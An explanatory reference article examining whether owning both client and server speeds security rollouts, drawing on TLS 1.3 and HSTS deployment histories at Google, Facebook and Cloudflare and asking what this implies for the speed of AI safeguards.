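# Control of both ends and the speed of safety rollouts: from TLS and HSTS to AI safeguards

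## What control of both ends means and where the claim comes from

A company controls both ends when it makes the software people use to reach an online service and runs the servers that provide it. Google makes the Chrome browser and operates Search, Gmail and YouTube. Facebook, now Meta, writes the phone apps that connect to its own data centres. Network researchers have suggested that such companies can deploy new web security mechanisms faster than others.

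Some AI developers similarly own both a model and the chatbot through which people use it. Others sell access to a model that other firms build into products, or publish the model for download. If owning both ends sped up security on the web, it might also speed up the measures that keep AI systems from causing harm. That inference depends on what owning both ends did on the web, and the evidence for that is weaker than the strongest version of the claim suggests.

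### Clients, servers and the handshake

A client is the program that opens a connection, such as a browser or a phone app, and a server is the machine that answers. To keep the connection private, both run Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the traffic and lets the client check that it has reached the right server. HTTPS is web traffic carried over TLS. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that develops most internet standards, published TLS 1.2 in 2008 and TLS 1.3 in August 2018.

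Every TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two machines agree on a version and on encryption keys. The client sends a ClientHello message listing what it supports. Up to TLS 1.2, this message carried a single version number, the highest the client supported. The server replies with a ServerHello that names the version to use, normally the highest the two have in common. A TLS 1.3 client that connects to a TLS 1.2 server therefore gets a TLS 1.2 connection. The connection works, but the user doesn't get the guarantees of TLS 1.3, such as forward secrecy, which stops an attacker who later steals the server's long-term key from decrypting traffic recorded earlier.

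The path between client and server often includes middleboxes, which are devices, such as corporate firewalls, that inspect or alter traffic. *Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web* (Holz, Hiller and colleagues, 2020) recounts that, while TLS 1.3 was still a draft, Google's trials showed that some servers and middleboxes dropped traffic with the unfamiliar version number. So from draft 16 on, the ClientHello gives its version as TLS 1.2 and lists the true versions in a separate extension, and from draft 22 on, the ServerHello does the same. Although Google owned a browser and a great many servers, it still had to redesign its messages to work with equipment that belonged to neither end.

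### The two-sided adoption formula

A server can only pick a version that the client has offered, so an upgrade on one side alone protects nobody. Let *c* be the share of connections whose client supports the new version, and *s* the share whose server does. If the two are independent, meaning that upgraded clients are no more likely than others to visit upgraded servers, then the protected share *u* is

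*u* ≈ *c* × *s*

All three quantities are measured in connections, so a busy server counts for more than an idle one. The formula also separates deployment (the share of servers or products that offer a mechanism) from use (the share of connections it protects), which adoption figures often blur together.

Holz and colleagues monitored traffic on North American research networks through late 2019. Fifteen months after the standard came out, nearly 60% of clients offered TLS 1.3 and 19.5% of connections used it, so roughly a third of servers, weighted by traffic, must have supported it (0.195 / 0.60 ≈ 0.33). They also scanned websites and found TLS 1.3 on 31% of the million most popular domains in November 2019. That is close to a third, although the scan counted each domain once instead of weighting by traffic. The figure was only 9.3% across all .com, .net and .org domains.

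*The Era of TLS 1.3* (Holz, Amann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier preprint by an overlapping team, reports data from the same monitors. In April 2019, 39.8% of clients offered some variant of TLS 1.3 and 4.6% of connections used one, which implies a server share of about 12%. Over the next seven months, the client share grew by half and the implied server share nearly tripled, so most of the growth in use came from servers catching up with browsers.

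Early adopters gain little because the two shares multiply. If a tenth of clients and a tenth of servers have upgraded, only 1% of connections are protected. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, call this a collective action problem, since each party gains almost nothing until the others upgrade. They cite DNSSEC, a set of extensions that authenticate the internet's directory of domain names, which dates from 2005 and still has single-digit adoption. Browsers supported HTTPS from the 1990s, so *c* was close to one and the pace depended on websites, yet in 2017 half of the most popular sites still defaulted to unencrypted connections. Bucknall and colleagues credit the eventual change to three things, none of which required anyone to own both ends: free and simple certificates from the Let's Encrypt project, browser warnings about insecure sites, and a US government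 mandate for federal websites.

The independence assumption fails when one company owns both the clients and the servers. In general, *u* equals *c* × *s* plus the covariance between client support and server support, and its maximum is the smaller of the two shares. On one campus network in April 2019, clients offered Facebook's private variant of TLS 1.3 in 2.03% of connections, and servers selected it in 2.05%. The small excess must be measurement noise, since no server can select what no client offered. Facebook's servers handled under 4% of all connections at that site, so if clients and servers had been paired at random, less than 0.1% of connections would have used the variant. A company whose apps connect mainly to its own servers can adopt a feature at both ends with a single decision, so use of the feature in that traffic isn't limited to *c* × *s*.

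### How the claim grew and then narrowed

The claim that control of both ends speeds up security rollouts goes back to *Mission Accomplished?*, a broad 2017 survey of the web by Amann, Gasser and colleagues. They measured how widely websites had adopted the protections that engineers developed after 2011, when attackers compromised DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They scanned 193 million domains and graded each mechanism by the effort it required of a site's administrator and the risk that a mistake would make the site unreachable. The mechanisms that required little effort and carried little risk had spread furthest. A signal that prevents attackers from forcing a connection down to an older TLS version needed no action from administrators, and 49.2 million domains supported it. Key pinning, which takes careful configuration and can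 lock visitors out, appeared on 6,616 domains.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates, had reached 7 million domains. In their summary, Amann and colleagues remarked that it "may be a special case in our study". Google had backed it heavily and, with a popular browser and a large web business, could support it on both client and server. The 2017 version of the claim concerns only one mechanism and one company, and the study doesn't compare Google's speed with anyone else's. The case may not have needed a special explanation. Amann and colleagues graded the most common form of Certificate Transparency as requiring no effort from site administrators and posing no risk to sites, so their general rule already predicted that it would spread.

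Two other observations in the same paper point the opposite way. Google told the researchers that its rollout of HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a header that makes browsers connect to a site only over HTTPS, was slow because it had to verify each service and subdomain individually before turning HSTS on. Google also turned TLS 1.3 on by default in Chrome in February 2017, then turned it off again because of compatibility problems.

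In the introduction to their 2019 preprint, Holz and colleagues presented this remark as a finding. They wrote that previous work had found evidence that Google's and Facebook's control of both endpoints "leads to new security mechanisms being deployed faster", and cited only *Mission Accomplished?* for this. The original remark was a comment on an exception, hedged with "may", and did not mention Facebook. The 2019 version added Facebook, dropped the hedge and read as a general causal statement about speed. Amann and Holz co-wrote both papers, so this was not an outsider's misreading.

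The preprint's results supported a more modest claim. Holz and colleagues attributed the quick start of TLS 1.3 primarily to a small set of cloud providers that hosted many domains and could activate the protocol for their customers. They credited control of both ends with letting Facebook try out private variants, and said that Amazon and Microsoft's Azure were at a disadvantage in planning a rollout because they lacked it.

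The 2020 journal version, which has three new co-authors, omits the sentence about earlier evidence. In it, Holz and colleagues give two reasons for the fast adoption. The first is a long experimentation phase, which allowed Facebook and Google to try the protocol "relatively risk-free" because they controlled both endpoints. The second is centralization, the concentration of many websites on a few providers, which they call "the major factor in the fast deployment of the final version". Cloudflare, which handles traffic for other companies' sites and makes no major browser, had the widest effect on websites. Centralization let it enable the protocol on a very large number of servers at once, but it relied on other companies' browsers to use it.

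The 2020 abstract retains a trace of the stronger claim, stating that Facebook and Google used their control both to experiment and to deploy at scale. Holz repeated that wording in *TLS 1.3* (2022), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. Traffic data document the experiments well, but none of these works tested whether the two companies finished sooner because they owned both ends. A test would need to compare companies with similar sizes and motives that differed in whether they owned both ends.

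### Four stages of a rollout

How much time the ownership can save depends on where a rollout spends its time. It helps to split one into four stages:

1. deciding to act;
2. building and testing the mechanism;
3. coordinating with outside parties whose software must also change;
4. reaching users, through app updates, new settings or changes on servers.

The division into stages is this reference's own, and none of the papers above uses it. The stages overlap in practice. For example, the TLS 1.3 drafts went through testing and outside negotiation at the same time for four years.

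Control of both ends clearly removes only the third stage. A company that owns the app and the server doesn't have to wait for anyone else, at least on its own traffic and if no middlebox interferes. It still has to want the mechanism and build it. Control helps indirectly with the second stage, which includes the "relatively risk-free" experiments. Facebook could test on live traffic without breaking anyone else's software, but its engineers still had to write the code and run the tests.

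The history of TLS 1.2 shows how much this matters, because people call the adoption of TLS 1.3 fast by comparing it with that of TLS 1.2. The IETF finished TLS 1.2 in 2008, and it hardly appeared in traffic before mid-2013. But OpenSSL, the dominant encryption library on Unix-like systems, supported it only from March 2012, Chrome from August 2013 and Mozilla's Firefox from April 2014. For most of those years the delay was in the first two stages, since much of the software needed to use TLS 1.2 did not yet exist. Google had owned a browser and a large web business since 2008, and it still took about five years to add TLS 1.2 to Chrome.

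The 2020 paper and the 2022 post disagree about what ended the delay. The paper credits published attacks on the older cryptography. In the post, Holz calls the effect of those attacks almost negligible and credits Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance in June 2013. On either account, the delay ended because the motive to act changed.

Owning both ends also matters less to the fourth stage than one might expect, because browser makers can push updates to their users whether or not they run popular websites. Mozilla, which had no web business comparable to Google's, made TLS 1.3 the default in Firefox in May 2018, five months before Chrome did.

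### Models, products and safeguards

An AI model is a program, usually the result of training on large amounts of data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Most people use models only as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer combines a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface to produce a chatbot. Under the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model likewise needs further components, such as an interface, to become an AI system. "Product" here means an AI system that a company offers to people. OpenAI owns both ChatGPT, which is a product, and the GPT models inside it. Other companies rent a model through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests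 to another, and build their own product around it.

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour of an AI system. Some safeguards are part of the model, as when a developer trains it to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model. A classifier, for example, is a second model that scores a prompt or an answer for a kind of harm and can block it. Still others, such as age checks and account bans, are part of the product. Who can change a safeguard depends on who runs the part that contains it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), the developer can no longer do any of these things with that copy.

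For AI, control of both ends means owning the model and the product. The question is whether developers who own both get safeguards to users sooner than others, and if so, at which of the four stages they save time. The answer depends largely on whether a safeguard has a third stage. A filter on the developer's own servers needs no matching change in the user's browser, so *c* is effectively one, and the protected share is the share of conversations that pass through the filter. The protected share depends on a second factor again when the safeguard relies on an API customer, a cloud reseller or a shared technical standard.

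No published study appears to have compared the speed of web security rollouts with that of AI safeguards. The closest work, by Bucknall and colleagues, compares internet protocols with protocols for AI agents, chiefly the Model Context Protocol, a common format through which agents use outside tools. That protocol has two sides, tool servers and clients. After the security firm OX Security disclosed a weakness in April 2026, one possible fix would have required developers on both sides to change their software together. Anthropic, which created the protocol, replied that the weakness lay outside the protocol's trust model and that developers of the host applications should guard against it. Bucknall and colleagues also say that concentrated control might help security, because a few people at the top could give it priority. They present this as a plausible tension with their worries about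 legitimacy, but give no evidence either way.

Economists have also studied common ownership of model and product. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) formally models a merger between a developer and the firm that deploys its AI. The merged firm pays no internal licence fee, so it puts more effort into adapting the model, but it can no longer switch to a rival's model that might be cheaper to adapt. The analysis covers economic welfare but not the speed of safeguards.

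*Building Trust* (2024) draws a one-paragraph analogy between the spread of HTTPS and the tools of AI safety. It attributes the success of HTTPS to easy tooling and argues that better tools should help AI safety too. But it cautions that engineers could add web security measures more or less independently of a product's main features, whereas making a model safer may mean limiting what it can do. Where that trade-off exists, an AI developer will take longer to decide to act and to build the safeguard, even if it owns the product as well as the model.

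## TLS 1.3 at Facebook, Google and Cloudflare

TLS 1.3 is the best-documented rollout supporting the claim about control of both ends. Cloudflare, which owned only servers, serves as an approximate comparison group for Facebook and Google, which owned both ends. Holz and colleagues followed all three companies from the draft stage until late 2019, more than a year after the IETF published the standard.

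### How Holz and colleagues measured the rollout

Their 2020 paper combines three kinds of data. One is active scans, in which a program connected to websites, offered TLS 1.3 and recorded the version each server chose. The team scanned 147 to 172 million domains from Aachen, Germany, between October 2017 and May 2019 to follow the drafts. It then scanned about 275 million domains from Sydney roughly once a month until November 2019 to follow the final version. The domain names came from registries and popularity rankings, so the scans mostly reached customers' websites and rarely the providers' own core machines.

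The figures for actual use come from the ICSI Notary, the project behind the North American monitors, which had recorded more than 400 billion TLS connections since 2012. Birghan and van der Merwe point out in *A Client-Side Seat to TLS Deployment* that the Notary's sites cover a narrow section of the population, mostly colleges and universities.

The third source was Lumen, an Android privacy app installed by more than 22,000 volunteers, which supplied 11.8 million connections from 56,221 apps. Lumen excludes browsers to protect the volunteers' privacy, so its data don't cover Chrome on phones. The team had no data from iPhones. It also had no server logs from any large provider, so no figure in the paper describes all of Google's or Facebook's traffic.

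### Facebook's private versions

Facebook was already using its control of both ends before TLS 1.3 was ready. A quarter of its users in countries such as India waited 600 milliseconds or more for a TLS connection, so its engineers wrote their own replacement, with cryptography borrowed from Google's QUIC protocol. Facebook could deploy it without the agreement of a standards body or another company. Facebook's *Building Zero protocol for fast, secure mobile connections* reports that within about a year the new protocol carried most of the traffic from the company's Android and iOS apps. It cut the time to set up a connection by 41% at the 75th percentile.

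Moving to TLS 1.3 was harder because Facebook's servers also had to work with other companies' browsers. Successive drafts were often incompatible, and two programs that implemented the same draft could still be incompatible because of a bug. If a company enabled a draft on its public servers and some outside client failed, it would have to switch the draft off for its own apps too.

Holz and colleagues describe how Facebook avoided this. The list of supported versions that draft 16 introduced had room for extra entries. The procedure went roughly as follows:

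1. Facebook implemented a draft, such as draft 23, and gave it a private version number. The company told the researchers that nothing else differed from the official draft.
2. It added the private version to its apps and its servers.
3. When an app connected, its ClientHello listed the private number, and Facebook's server selected it.
4. When a browser or a researcher's scanner connected, it did not offer the private number. The server chose an official draft or an older version of TLS instead.
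5. If an outside client had trouble with the official draft, Facebook could deal with that separately while its apps stayed on the private version.
6. When the next draft was ready, Facebook repeated the process with a new number.

The Android data contain four of these versions, numbered 20, 22, 23 and 26 after the drafts they copied. The apps supported them from early 2017, but only the last two carried much traffic. Version 26 replaced version 23 almost completely around May 2018, about as fast as a large population of phones can change. The apps then stayed on version 26 until at least November 2019, more than a year after the final standard came out. Holz and colleagues found no difference between the protocol in draft 26 and in the standard, so the delay did no harm. But it shows that a company that controls both ends can move ahead of the public timetable or fall behind it.

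Support for the official drafts on Facebook's public domains reached about 83% by early 2018. In August 2018, Facebook's *Deploying TLS 1.3 at scale with Fizz* reported that more than 50% of the company's internet traffic used TLS 1.3, and the company expected that share to rise as browsers and other apps added support. Moving some of the remaining traffic to TLS 1.3 therefore depended on support in clients that Facebook did not make.

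### Cloudflare's servers without a browser

Cloudflare enabled TLS 1.3 for customers on its free and lower-priced plans in September 2016, nearly two years before the standard was published. By October 2017, Cloudflare accounted for 75% of the domains on which Holz and colleagues found the protocol. In May 2019, it served only 13.5% of the TLS domains in the Alexa top million, a popularity ranking of websites, but 59.8% of those with TLS 1.3. About 21.7% of the TLS domains in the ranking had TLS 1.3, so roughly 96% of Cloudflare's must have had it (0.598 × 0.217 / 0.135 ≈ 0.96).

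According to Cloudflare, only 0.06% of connections to its customers' sites used TLS 1.3 in December 2017, fifteen months after the company launched support for it. By May 2018, the share had risen to 5–6% because Chrome and Firefox had enabled the protocol. Three months later, Facebook announced that its own share was more than 50%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Facebook's traffic comes largely from its own apps and Cloudflare's comes from everyone's browsers, but that difference is what control of both ends means. Cloudflare had enabled TLS 1.3 on its servers but had to wait for browser makers to do the same in their browsers.

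### The middlebox failures

Browser support for TLS 1.3 was delayed mostly by the need for a fix for network equipment between browsers and servers. *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, Sullivan's December 2017 post on Cloudflare's blog, explains why an upgrade that should have been routine took browser makers more than a year.

The first problem was that, in many measurements, more than 3% of servers disconnected when they received the new version number, instead of falling back to TLS 1.2. Browsers had encountered the same fault when they introduced TLS 1.2, and most had handled it by retrying with older and older versions until a connection succeeded. But an attacker could fake connection failures to force a browser down to SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS from the 1990s. In October 2014, researchers published POODLE, an attack that exploited a flaw in SSL 3.0. Firefox removed the retry in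 2015 and Chrome in 2016, and neither browser's developers wanted to restore it. The separate version list in draft 16 made the retry unnecessary, because most of the faulty servers ignored the list.

In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox turned on draft 18 of TLS 1.3 for a fraction of their users. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, reported that about 1.7% of handshakes with a test service failed under TLS 1.2 and 7.7% failed under TLS 1.3. Sullivan identifies the service as Gmail, so the failure rate rose even though Google owned both the browser and the server. For Firefox's connections to Cloudflare, the failure rate rose less, from 2.2% to 3.9%. For some users, TLS 1.3 failed on every website they tried.

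The cause was middleboxes, which read the unencrypted start of each handshake and relied on it keeping the same format. TLS 1.3 dropped several fields that had been in every version for about twenty years, such as a session identifier, and encrypted the server's certificate, which earlier versions sent in the open. Some middleboxes blocked handshakes that lacked these fields or a visible certificate. Engineers call this ossification. When part of a protocol could vary but never does, people build equipment that depends on it staying the same.

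Google withdrew the trial and spent the next six Chrome releases testing variants. Kyle Nekritz, an engineer at Facebook, proposed the one that worked, which made every TLS 1.3 handshake look like a resumed TLS 1.2 session. It restored the old fields and put a meaningless value in the session identifier. When a client resumes a TLS 1.2 session, the server doesn't send its certificate again, so a middlebox shouldn't require one. In Chrome's tests, the failure rate with this change was 1.2%, slightly below the 1.4% for TLS 1.2. The IETF adopted the change in draft 22.

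Owning a popular service made these experiments convenient for Google, but Mozilla managed without one. Rescorla (2017) reported in *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* that Firefox's results confirmed Google's. Each participating browser tried all the variants, fetching a page from Google's mail server. Cloudflare also helped Mozilla with its measurements. A browser maker can apparently test a new version of TLS using another company's server, provided that server supports it.

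The difficulties didn't end with draft 22. In December 2017, Chrome 63 enabled what was in effect that draft for 95% of the users who had updated. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, listed what broke:

- Some Canon printers used an encryption library that had already assigned extension number 40 to an experimental feature. TLS 1.3 used the same number for its encryption keys, so the connection failed.
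- Cisco's Firepower firewalls, when set to decrypt traffic, copied parts of the browser's message that they did not understand into their own message to the server. The server then took the firewall for a TLS 1.3 client.
- One user reported that the web-scanning feature of Avast's antivirus software broke TLS 1.3 connections, though Google could not reproduce the fault.

Google ended the experiment on 19 December, "hopefully ensuring a quiet Christmas". The IETF resolved the conflict over the extension number in draft 23.

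Chrome shipped a draft version of TLS 1.3 to its ordinary users in March 2018, according to Chromium's *Intent to Implement and Ship*. The final version followed in October with Chrome 70. Firefox was five months ahead of Chrome if only Chrome's final version counts, but Chrome was about two months ahead if drafts count. Middleboxes delayed Google by about thirteen months, from the first trial to the March release.

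Even then, one protection was missing. When a TLS 1.3 server uses an older version, it puts a marker in the otherwise random value it sends, so that the browser can detect an attacker who has forced the downgrade. Some middleboxes copied the server's random value instead of generating their own, which made legitimate connections look like attacks. Benjamin (2018), in *TLS 1.3 updates from Chrome*, traced the fault to devices from Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. Google had told Cisco in December 2017, and Cisco released its fix eight months later. Chrome 70 shipped with the check switched off. Deployment figures did not include the check, so a count of TLS 1.3 connections would not show that it was off.

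### GREASE

The lasting remedy for ossification is to keep varying the parts of a protocol that are meant to vary. David Benjamin of the Chrome team proposed a way to do this called GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility). A browser that uses GREASE adds meaningless values from a reserved set to the lists of versions, ciphers and extensions in its ClientHello. A correct server ignores these values, while a faulty one fails when its developers are still testing it instead of years later when a new version of the protocol arrives.

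Holz and colleagues report that 56.7% of the connections they monitored contained a GREASE value. The 2019 preprint gives the same figure, but apparently only for connections whose client sent the new version list, so the share of all connections may have been lower. Sullivan notes that GREASE tests servers but not middleboxes, and it can't expose a device like the Canon printers, which had trouble with one particular number. But any company with a popular browser can deploy it alone, without website owners' cooperation.

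### How the providers compare

Holz and colleagues matched each domain and connection to the internet addresses of large providers to see which companies had moved to TLS 1.3. The table below gives the share of hosted domains that supported TLS 1.3 and each provider's share of connections in May 2019. Cloudflare's domain figure is the estimate worked out above.

| Provider | Major browser | Domains with TLS 1.3 | Share of TLS 1.3 connections | Share of all TLS connections |
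|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | No, but its own phone apps | About 83% by early 2018 | 26.8% | 3.0% |
| Cloudflare | No | About 96% in May 2019 | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Google | Chrome | Nearly 5% in early 2019, 40% in May, nearly 60% in November | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Squarespace | No | None before February 2019, nearly 90% by March | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Amazon | No | About 4% in November 2019 | 0.3% | 28.6% |
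| Microsoft Azure | Edge | Under 2% in November 2019 | Under 0.1% | 8.6% |
| GoDaddy | No | Practically none in November 2019 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

In early 2019, Google's domains trailed those of Squarespace, a company that builds and hosts small websites, in TLS 1.3 adoption, although Google had pushed for the protocol and owned both ends. The jump from 5% to 40% may be partly due to the move from Aachen to Sydney, which brought a different scanning program. More importantly, these domains belong mostly to Google's customers, so they are weak evidence about Gmail or Search. Google received half of all TLS 1.3 connections in the monitored networks. Facebook received more than a quarter, although it had fewer than one in a thousand of the domains.

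Those shares partly reflect how popular the two companies are. Dividing each provider's share of TLS 1.3 connections by its share of all TLS connections removes that effect and gives about 8.9 for Facebook, 5.3 for Cloudflare, 2.3 for Google and 0.01 for Amazon. A connection to Facebook was about four times as likely to use TLS 1.3 as a connection to Google, and a connection to Cloudflare was more than twice as likely. This is a rough comparison from one set of research networks, but Cloudflare, which owned only one end, ranks between Facebook and Google, which each owned both.

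Android probably explains some of Google's lag. Most Android apps use the operating system's encryption, and Google did not make TLS 1.3 the default there until Android 10, in September 2019. Many phones get such updates late. Facebook did not have to wait for Android because it put its own encryption library inside its apps. Google owned the operating system, but it had far more clients to update, and they updated more slowly.

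### TLS 1.2 against TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3 spread much faster than TLS 1.2, which didn't carry half of the monitored connections until mid-2014, about six years after its publication. According to Birghan and van der Merwe, TLS 1.3 passed half of desktop Firefox's connections in October 2020, a little over two years after the standard was published. In *TLS 1.3 in Practice*, Lee, Kim and Kwon (2021) scanned the top million websites daily for 837 days and found that TLS 1.3 adoption passed 15% within 264 days of the standard's approval, a level TLS 1.2 had taken about five years to reach.

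These comparisons make the difference look larger than it was. The five-year figure comes from a different sample of 170,000 popular sites. The comparisons also count TLS 1.3's time from its approval in August 2018, when Cloudflare had been running drafts for almost two years. Lee and colleagues already found the protocol on 11.78% of sites in their first scan, five weeks after approval. Counted from Cloudflare's launch, TLS 1.3 took about 31 months to reach 15%, which is still roughly half the time TLS 1.2 needed.

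Either attacks or the Snowden disclosures hastened the adoption of TLS 1.2, but no comparable emergency preceded TLS 1.3, so companies must have had another reason to adopt it.

### Which explanation fits the cases

Speed is the obvious possible explanation for the early adoption of TLS 1.3. TLS 1.2 normally needs two round trips between client and server before the client can send any data, and TLS 1.3 needs one. Lee and colleagues measured handshakes that were 57.9% to 77.1% shorter on average, depending on the region. Cloudflare (2016) advertised connections more than 20% faster, and Facebook had built a protocol for the same purpose. Speed explains well why large companies acted without an attack to prompt them, but not who acted first. Websites on rented cloud machines are often far from their visitors and stood to gain the most, up to 91.1%, yet sites at Amazon and Azure were among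 the last to move.

Until draft 22, no browser maker could enable TLS 1.3 without breaking connections for some of its users, not even Google, which controlled both a browser and servers. Once the protocol was disguised well enough to pass through middleboxes, its use on Cloudflare's network rose about a hundredfold in five months. The design explains the timing of the rollout, but it hardly explains the difference between Squarespace and GoDaddy, which faced the same protocol and the same middleboxes.

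Centralization explains more of the pattern in websites. TLS 1.3 support among Squarespace sites rose from zero to nearly 90% within weeks because Squarespace runs the server software for all its customers. Lee and colleagues compared sites whose platform manages encryption for them with sites whose owners manage it themselves. Among sites that had adopted TLS 1.3 by the end of 2020, about 40% of the platform-managed sites had supported it throughout the study, compared with about 5% of the owner-managed sites. National figures show the same pattern. In Sweden, support under the country's .se domain rose from 4.5% to 38.6% in three months, and a single hosting company, one.com, accounted for 86% of the Swedish domains with TLS 1.3. Support stayed under 5% in France and Japan, where many smaller hosts share the market.

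But a large provider can also hold many sites back. GoDaddy hosted 15.2% of the .com, .net and .org domains that used TLS, more than any other provider in the comparison, and left TLS 1.3 off. Centralization also matters less over time. By the end of 2020, 60% of the sites with TLS 1.3 had owners who managed their own encryption.

Control of both ends can't have been necessary for fast deployment, because Cloudflare and Squarespace deployed quickly without it. It wasn't sufficient either, because Microsoft had it and was slow. Holz and colleagues had suggested in their preprint that Azure was at a disadvantage because it lacked control of the client, but Microsoft made the Edge browser. The more likely reason for Azure's slow deployment is that it largely rents out machines on which customers install their own server software, so Microsoft could not upgrade their sites by changing a setting.

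Owning both ends does seem to have helped turn deployment into use. Cloudflare had TLS 1.3 on most of its domains for more than a year while almost nobody used it, whereas Facebook's apps could use each private version as soon as both the app and the server were ready. Even this advantage is hard to separate from motive, because Facebook had spent years helping to write the standard and badly wanted faster connections in its apps. A company that controlled both ends but cared less about speed might have moved more slowly, as Microsoft did.

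### Adoption by 2026

Eight years after TLS 1.3 was standardized, the differences between providers mostly no longer matter. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found TLS 1.3 on 576,464 popular sites, TLS 1.2 on 70,395 and TLS 1.0 on 106. TLS 1.3 accounted for about 89% of the sites with a recorded version, up from about 68% in 2022. Helme credits much of the recent progress in web encryption to defaults set by hosting platforms, browsers and certificate authorities, which site owners often didn't have to change.

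TechnologyChecker's *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) gives provisional figures for traffic to the sites that Cloudflare serves. In the third quarter of 2026, 72.70% of encrypted requests used TLS 1.3 directly, 21.19% used it inside QUIC, which has TLS 1.3 built in, and 6.10% still used TLS 1.2. In December 2017, TLS 1.3's share on Cloudflare's network was 0.06%.

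## HSTS at Google and default encryption in Messenger

Facebook's apps changed from one private version of TLS 1.3 to the next about as fast as phones could install updates, but the company took more than seven years to make Messenger's optional end-to-end encryption the default. Google was also slow, turning on HSTS for its main search site almost four years after the IETF published the standard. Both companies owned the client and the server in these cases too, so something other than ownership must have determined how fast the rollouts went.

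### How HSTS stops HTTPS stripping

A website can support HTTPS and still leave its visitors exposed, because an attacker on the network may be able to keep their browsers from using it. Kranch and Bonneau, in *Upgrading HTTPS in Mid-Air*, their 2015 survey of HSTS, describe this attack, which is called HTTPS stripping. It works as follows:

1. A customer on public Wi-Fi types a bank's address without "https://", so the browser sends its first request over unencrypted HTTP.
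2. The bank's server would normally reply with a redirect to the HTTPS address, but the attacker intercepts the exchange.
3. The attacker opens an HTTPS connection to the bank and passes the pages on to the customer over HTTP, changing each secure link to an insecure one.
4. The customer logs in, and the attacker reads the password.

The attacker does not need to break any encryption. The customer could notice that the padlock is missing from the address bar, but in the user studies that Kranch and Bonneau cite, more than 90% of people did not. A program called sslstrip automated the attack in 2009.

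HSTS removes the insecure first request. A site that uses it adds a line like this to its HTTPS responses:

`Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000; includeSubDomains`

The browser stores this policy for the number of seconds given by max-age. During that time it changes every HTTP address for the site to HTTPS before sending anything, and doesn't let the user click past a certificate warning. Each new visit restarts this period. The optional includeSubDomains setting extends the policy to every subdomain, so a policy for example.com also covers mail.example.com. Browsers ignore the header if it arrives over plain HTTP or a connection with a certificate error.

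A browser that has never visited a site has no HSTS policy for it, so the first visit is still exposed. To protect that visit, Chrome has shipped since 2010 with a preload list, a built-in list of sites it contacts only over HTTPS. Firefox based its own list on Chrome's. From mid-2014, site owners could apply through a web form if their site redirected visitors to HTTPS and sent an HSTS header with includeSubDomains and a max-age of at least 18 weeks. Google staff still reviewed the requests by hand, and accepted sites took months to appear in a released version of the browser.

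### What a mistake costs

HSTS prevents a browser from falling back to HTTP, even when only HTTP works. If a site's HTTPS breaks *t* seconds after a visitor last loaded the site, the visitor's browser will refuse plain HTTP for another (max-age − *t*) seconds.

A longer max-age makes the lockout last longer and affect more people. With max-age=86400 (one day in seconds), the lockout lasts at most a day and affects only people who visited in the previous 24 hours. With max-age=31536000 (one year), it lasts up to a year and affects everyone who visited in the previous year.

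A site can cancel its HSTS policy by sending max-age=0, but browsers accept this only over a valid HTTPS connection. If an expired certificate caused the lockout, the owner can end it by renewing the certificate. An old service on a forgotten subdomain that never supported HTTPS is harder to fix. Once the parent domain sends includeSubDomains, browsers that have stored the policy can't reach that service until someone adds HTTPS support or withdraws the policy.

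A short max-age is safer for the site but protects visitors less. If the max-age is one day, someone who visits once a week may make an unprotected first request every time.

### Google's HSTS rollout

The IETF published HSTS as a standard in November 2012. Two years later, Kranch and Bonneau found 60 Google domains with an HSTS policy on Chrome's preload list. Google sent the HSTS header from only 21 of them, including its login page, accounts.google.com. The other 39 relied on the list alone, which left them open to stripping in other browsers. Because Google controlled both ends, it could protect Chrome users without changing its servers.

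HSTS did not cover Google's search pages, even in Chrome. Kranch and Bonneau report that Google had decided to keep google.com and more than 200 national versions available over plain HTTP for schools, libraries and other places that had to filter adult content. The filters, like the middleboxes that delayed TLS 1.3, were part of neither the browser nor the server.

Google turned on HSTS for www.google.com in July 2016. Brown (2016) wrote on Google's security blog that implementing HSTS is ordinarily "a relatively basic process" but that Google first had to do work most sites could skip. Some of its HTTPS pages still loaded images or scripts over HTTP (mixed content). Google also had to fix bad links and redirects that led back to HTTP, and update legacy services. HSTS makes the browser request all of these over HTTPS, and any that aren't available over HTTPS stop working.

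While preparing for HSTS, Google accidentally broke its Santa Tracker just before Christmas 2015. The company therefore began with a max-age of one day and planned to raise it to at least a year over the following months.

In April 2017, Amann and colleagues checked the ten most popular domains. They found facebook.com, wikipedia.org and reddit.com on the HSTS preload list, but no HSTS on google.com, google.co.in or youtube.com. By then www.google.com had the HSTS header, but when a person typed "google.com", the first request went to the base domain, and an attacker could still intercept it.

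Google said it had to verify each service individually. That explains why it could not protect all of google.com at once, but not why it left the base domain without any policy, since a site can send the HSTS header without includeSubDomains and leave its subdomains unaffected. Google had made an exception to the rules of Chrome's list by adding facebook.com, which did not set includeSubDomains. The school filters can't fully explain the missing policy either, since Google had already turned on HSTS for www.google.com. Facebook got this protection for its main domain before Google did, although it had no browser of its own and had to rely on Google's.

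### HSTS on the wider web

Other websites were slow to adopt HSTS too, and many made mistakes. In November 2014, Kranch and Bonneau found that 12,593 of the million most popular sites tried to set the header, about 1.1% of those that responded. Only 5,099 did so without a serious error. The most common fault was failing to redirect visitors from HTTP to HTTPS, so some visitors never received the header. PayPal also sent a malformed header, although one of its engineers was the lead author of the standard.

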